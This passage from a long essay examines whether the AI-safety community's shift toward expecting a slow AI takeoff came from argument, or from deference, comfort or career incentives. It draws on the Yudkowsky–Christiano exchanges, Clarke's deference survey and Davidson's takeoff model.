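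Shah thought the difference could be thousands of times larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance is 50%. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and he lowered his guess at Yudkowsky's estimate when he learned that Bensinger doubted the figure. Ngo replied that people should compare whole worldviews and the policies they recommend, rather than borrow one number at a time. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview perhaps 15% or 20%.

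Neither Ngo nor Garfinkel was simply following Yudkowsky or Christiano. Yudkowsky had once accused Ngo of too much modesty. Ngo closed his second comment, a reply to Garfinkel, by calling for an end to modest epistemology.

### Incentives to expect AI soon

Three years earlier Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had accused people in AI of exaggerating how soon AGI would come. She argued that projects that promise quick results attract more funding, and that rivals who seem close to success give everyone a reason to spend. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave it more than a billion euros, but by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Another was Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of 1982. Some American scientists later said privately that colleagues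 had overstated the Japanese threat to get money from their own government.

She also described pressure on critics. A well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, arguing that getting people to think about them might bring AGI closer. She noted that when an organisation keeps its reasons for expecting AGI soon secret, outsiders can't refute its claim. She thought most people were deceiving themselves in ways that suited them, rather than consciously lying.

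One reader of Taylor's essay objected that most of the people he knew who expected AI soon worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people she criticised were professors, so company incentives could not explain their views. But nonprofits also need donors, and it is easier to raise money for an urgent problem. There is a more serious objection to Taylor's argument. She wrote that if she had found the technical arguments convincing, she would have written a substantially different essay or none. Her social explanation, like Yudkowsky's, therefore assumes that the technical arguments are poor, so it can't be used to show that they are.

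Taylor thought people felt drawn to early dates, while Yudkowsky's character Humbali felt drawn to the later dates of the people around him. Both writers could be right about different groups, such as company founders and effective altruists. The pressure Taylor described may work against the slow-takeoff view, since early dates leave less time for the economy to speed up beforehand.

### Christiano in 2022

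In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of more than forty reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied within weeks with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022). On takeoff, he agreed with Yudkowsky that the broader intellectual world seems to "wildly overestimate" the time between AI's first large effects and an unrecognisably transformed world. He expected years rather than decades, saw a real chance of months, and thought this made AI harder to align.

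This fits poorly with the idea that Christiano chose his view to look respectable, at least to people outside AI safety, because he was telling them that AI was more dangerous than they thought. It's harder to rule out the milder charge that he split the difference out of modesty, since he expected years, which lies between the decades that outsiders expected and the days or weeks of the old MIRI picture. But he had reasons for his view. He expected AI systems to be fast and cheap enough to transform the world well before they understood most of it better than people do. He also objected to comparing AI training to natural selection. He thought animal breeding was a closer comparison, because developers can choose what to select for.

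Christiano said that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". Much of Yudkowsky's case rested on intuitions that Yudkowsky thought the last twenty years had supported, so Christiano repeated his offer to compare forecasts. He compared their dispute to one between two mathematicians who disagree about whether a theorem is true. Each may have excellent intuitions from years of proving similar theorems, but they settle the matter by looking for a proof. Bensinger has answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that "the journey is a lot harder to predict than the destination", just as someone could know from physics that people would one day reach the Moon without knowing when.

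The replies to Christiano's post contain some of the best evidence on whether his readers were merely following him. Shah wrote that he would have agreed with almost all the claims even if he hadn't known whose they were. He listed exceptions, including Christiano's claim that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete before it surpassed human understanding of the world. Christiano agreed that this claim was wrong and struck it out.

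Another researcher had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky before Christiano posted his, and was pleased to find that the two overlapped considerably. The earlier list can't have been copied from Christiano's post, though years of reading him may have shaped it. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private and wondered if people had been afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did. He said he would give the same explanation for how quickly the tone of AI safety darkened after he announced that everyone was going to die. On this account, both optimists and pessimists had been hiding views they already held rather than deferring, so published opinion would be a poor record of what people believed and when they came to believe it.

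A later comment under the post said that where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed, most people working on the problem had always been closer to Christiano. Garfinkel had a similar impression of opinion on takeoff, but neither he nor the commenter had counted how many people held each view.

### Whom people said they trusted

Sam Clarke, who had helped run the 2020 survey of failure scenarios, tried to measure deference on AI timelines in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke 2022). He noticed that people liked to ask one another for their timelines but rarely said where their answers came from. He suspected that few had worked out a view for themselves, and that people were treating one another's answers as independent when they all came from about the same ten people.

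If he was right, agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose 91 people each estimate a date, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of only 0.1. Their average is then about as reliable as the average of nine people whose errors are unrelated (91 / (1 + 90 × 0.1) ≈ 9). With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is about two.

Clarke attached a survey to his post, at Kokotajlo's suggestion. Anyone who saw it could answer, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum did so in October 2022. They named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines, and could name themselves if they relied on their own judgment. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) gives the results:

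- The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other.
- Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them.
- Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall picture.

Clarke and his collaborator then grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in one group, which they called the Open Philanthropy cluster, though they noted that it could have had other names. They put Yudkowsky and MIRI in another.

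The survey shows that many people said openly that they deferred, and that several of those they trusted had links to the field's largest funder, but not that they deferred to please the funder. One sample statement in Clarke's post, meant to illustrate clear reporting, is from someone who defers to Cotra "because she seems to have thought the most about it". Cotra had written the longest public forecast, so she would probably have ranked near the top if people chose sensibly whom to trust. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky ranked alongside Christiano and Karnofsky, so people also deferred to those who rejected slow takeoff.

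Clarke himself pointed out most of the survey's limitations. The respondents were self-selected, and he asked them to rank people rather than say how much weight they gave each one. People also disagree about how much checking turns a borrowed view into one's own. Someone who enters their own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet after half an hour's thought could call the result borrowed or their own. A commenter suspected that respondents exaggerated their independence, even in anonymous answers, because it is embarrassing to admit to having none.

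The main problem for the takeoff dispute is that Clarke asked about dates. A person could take 2040 from Cotra and still have their own view of whether the change would take a month or five years. Clarke also ran the survey only once, four years after Christiano's essay, so it can't show how anyone's opinion had formed. Cotra's revision of her median that year, from about 2050 to about 2040, would have made a good test. If Clarke had recorded people's dates before and after it, he could have seen whether those who deferred to her also moved by ten years, and whether they had read her reasons.

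### Putting a number on takeoff

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model and made the most detailed quantitative case for a takeoff lasting years. That view was already common by then. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years, with a substantial chance of less than one.

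In the model, companies spend more on AI as it becomes more useful, and AI takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. If AI can do half of that research, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which in effect doubles their number there. At 80% there are five times as many, and at 90% ten times. AI therefore takes over the last tasks much faster than the early ones, as long as researchers can move between tasks and have enough computers for their experiments.

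The length of takeoff then depends on the gap between the two kinds of AI and on the speed of progress. Suppose that AI able to do everything needs ten thousand times as much effective computation as AI able to do 20%. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra had expected, crossing the gap takes about seven years. At the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI's measurements imply for the early 2020s, it takes about four. Both times would be shorter if AI sped up AI progress.

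Christiano's 2018 argument left open how long the weaker AI would be around, and Davidson supplied an estimate. His model assumes that more computation lets AI do steadily more tasks, so it does not test the continuity view, and someone who expects a sudden jump to general intelligence would reject that assumption. His measure also differs from Christiano's test. AI could take three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% without the economy first doubling in four years, because businesses may be slow to use what AI can already do.

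Nobody could have adopted slow takeoff in 2018 because of Davidson's model. That helps Yudkowsky's case a little, since much of the argument for slow takeoff had not been written when opinion shifted. But people often hold reasonable views before anyone has worked out the details, and the model belongs to the same tradition as the essays of 2018. If Davidson had found that takeoff would last thirty years, or a week, the earlier believers would have seemed to be guessing. His median of three years is close to what Christiano had expected, though a modeller at Open Philanthropy may have been more likely to notice an error if it produced a surprising answer.

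### Motives after the 2025 book

The argument about motives returned in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher William MacAskill, a cofounder of effective altruism, posted a critical review on Twitter, partly about takeoff. He thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, in his view, people could use many AI workers to help align the next generation and would learn what the first superintelligent systems were like. He called it misguided to say that a gradual ramp-up has little or no value.

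In a public reply, Bensinger treated MacAskill as someone who thought things were basically going well. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, told him this was "a ridiculous straw man". As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, considered that risk far too high, and thought the AI companies were reckless. Shlegeris asked how Bensinger had interpreted MacAskill's statement that the risk of takeover is "enormously important".

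Bensinger said the line hadn't stuck out to him. He had taken it mainly as MacAskill's way of telling readers that he did not dismiss the risk entirely, which would make his criticism of the book more convincing. Bensinger also still partly associated MacAskill with his older, more relaxed views. He admitted being overconfident and apologised in case he had misunderstood, but maintained that MacAskill had been cagey and that the review would mislead most of its readers. Bensinger added that MacAskill had not confirmed either interpretation, and that he himself was mostly deferring to Shlegeris and others about what MacAskill was likely to think.

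Shlegeris saw this as part of a pattern, writing that when someone gives a reason why things will probably be fine, people at MIRI often hear a plan that is guaranteed to work. If he is right, this could also explain part of the original accusation. "Takeoff will probably be slow, so we may get some warning" is a much weaker claim than "takeoff will be slow, so we'll be fine", and only the stronger one is especially comforting. The two men were arguing about one review, and Shlegeris often disagreed with MIRI, so this is an informed opinion and not a finding. But Ngo had already had to correct a similar guess in 2021.

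### What each social explanation predicts

A person can have good reasons for a belief and still hold it partly because of bias. In MIRI's early 2022 open discussion of the 2021 conversations, one participant said a friend kept telling him that his arguments came from a particular bias. He checked his reasoning, found it sound and rejected the accusation. Later he concluded that they had both been right, because he had a good reason for his view and also had the bias.

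The explanations are therefore easiest to separate where they predict something that ordinary persuasion does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts and persuasion doesn't | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | People accept arguments for slow takeoff more easily than equally good arguments against it | In 2021 Shah moved towards fast takeoff because of one of Yudkowsky's arguments; nobody has tested a larger group |
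| Deference | People change their views when someone they trust does, even without a new argument | The reaction to Yudkowsky's April 2022 essay, which was about doom |
| Funding and careers | People whose work needs a slow takeoff believe in it more than equally well-read people whose work doesn't | Nobody has published such a comparison |

It is harder to tell whether opinion shifted because MIRI was silent or because people were persuaded, since under either explanation MIRI's reply of late 2021 should have moved opinion back if it was good. Readers could also have learned before the reply that MIRI's silence did not mean it agreed with Christiano. Bensinger says so in the forum thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, and explains that MIRI had not answered because of other demands on its time.

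Comfort is the hardest explanation to test, because people can all err in the same direction without wishful thinking. Yudkowsky told Shah that people become too optimistic when they combine attractive features without checking that one mechanism could produce them all. Matthew Gray, who took part in MIRI's discussion, illustrated this with whole numbers. Half are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent will conclude that a quarter are both. Shah replied that the same mistake can make people too pessimistic. Half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so the same method gives an eighth that are both, but the correct figure is a quarter.

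Gray answered that the mistakes don't cancel out when people are searching for a solution, because they need only one case that works and the faulty method keeps supplying cases that don't exist. Shah agreed that such a search would mislead, but denied that he reasoned this way. In such a search, if ten independent plans each seem to have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works comes to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and any overestimate for the individual plans raises the total too. They were discussing how likely AI is to go well, not takeoff, but the same habit could make a smooth takeoff look more likely than it is. It would affect people who had never spoken to one another, whereas conformity should produce similar views among people who work together or read the same authors.

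The career explanation has a plausible mechanism. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more sense it makes to build the capacity to steer government and corporate policy, and the less to settle every technical detail in advance. People who work on policy might therefore like the idea of a slow takeoff. But people who already expect a slow takeoff have a good reason to go into policy, so a survey that found more gradualists there would not show which came first. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about takeoff before they chose a career, and again a few years later.

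People could still clearly distinguish persuasion from conformity by checking whether researchers became less confident in slow takeoff as their timelines shortened. In 2022, by one reader's account, Christiano gave about a 15% chance to the most dramatic changes arriving by 2030, and the reader thought that if Christiano raised this to 50%, he would have to expect a faster takeoff. Many people have since moved their dates much earlier, while the world economy has kept growing at about its usual rate. Those who accepted slow takeoff because of Christiano's argument about economic growth should therefore have become less confident in it, while those who picked it up from colleagues would have had no particular reason to change.
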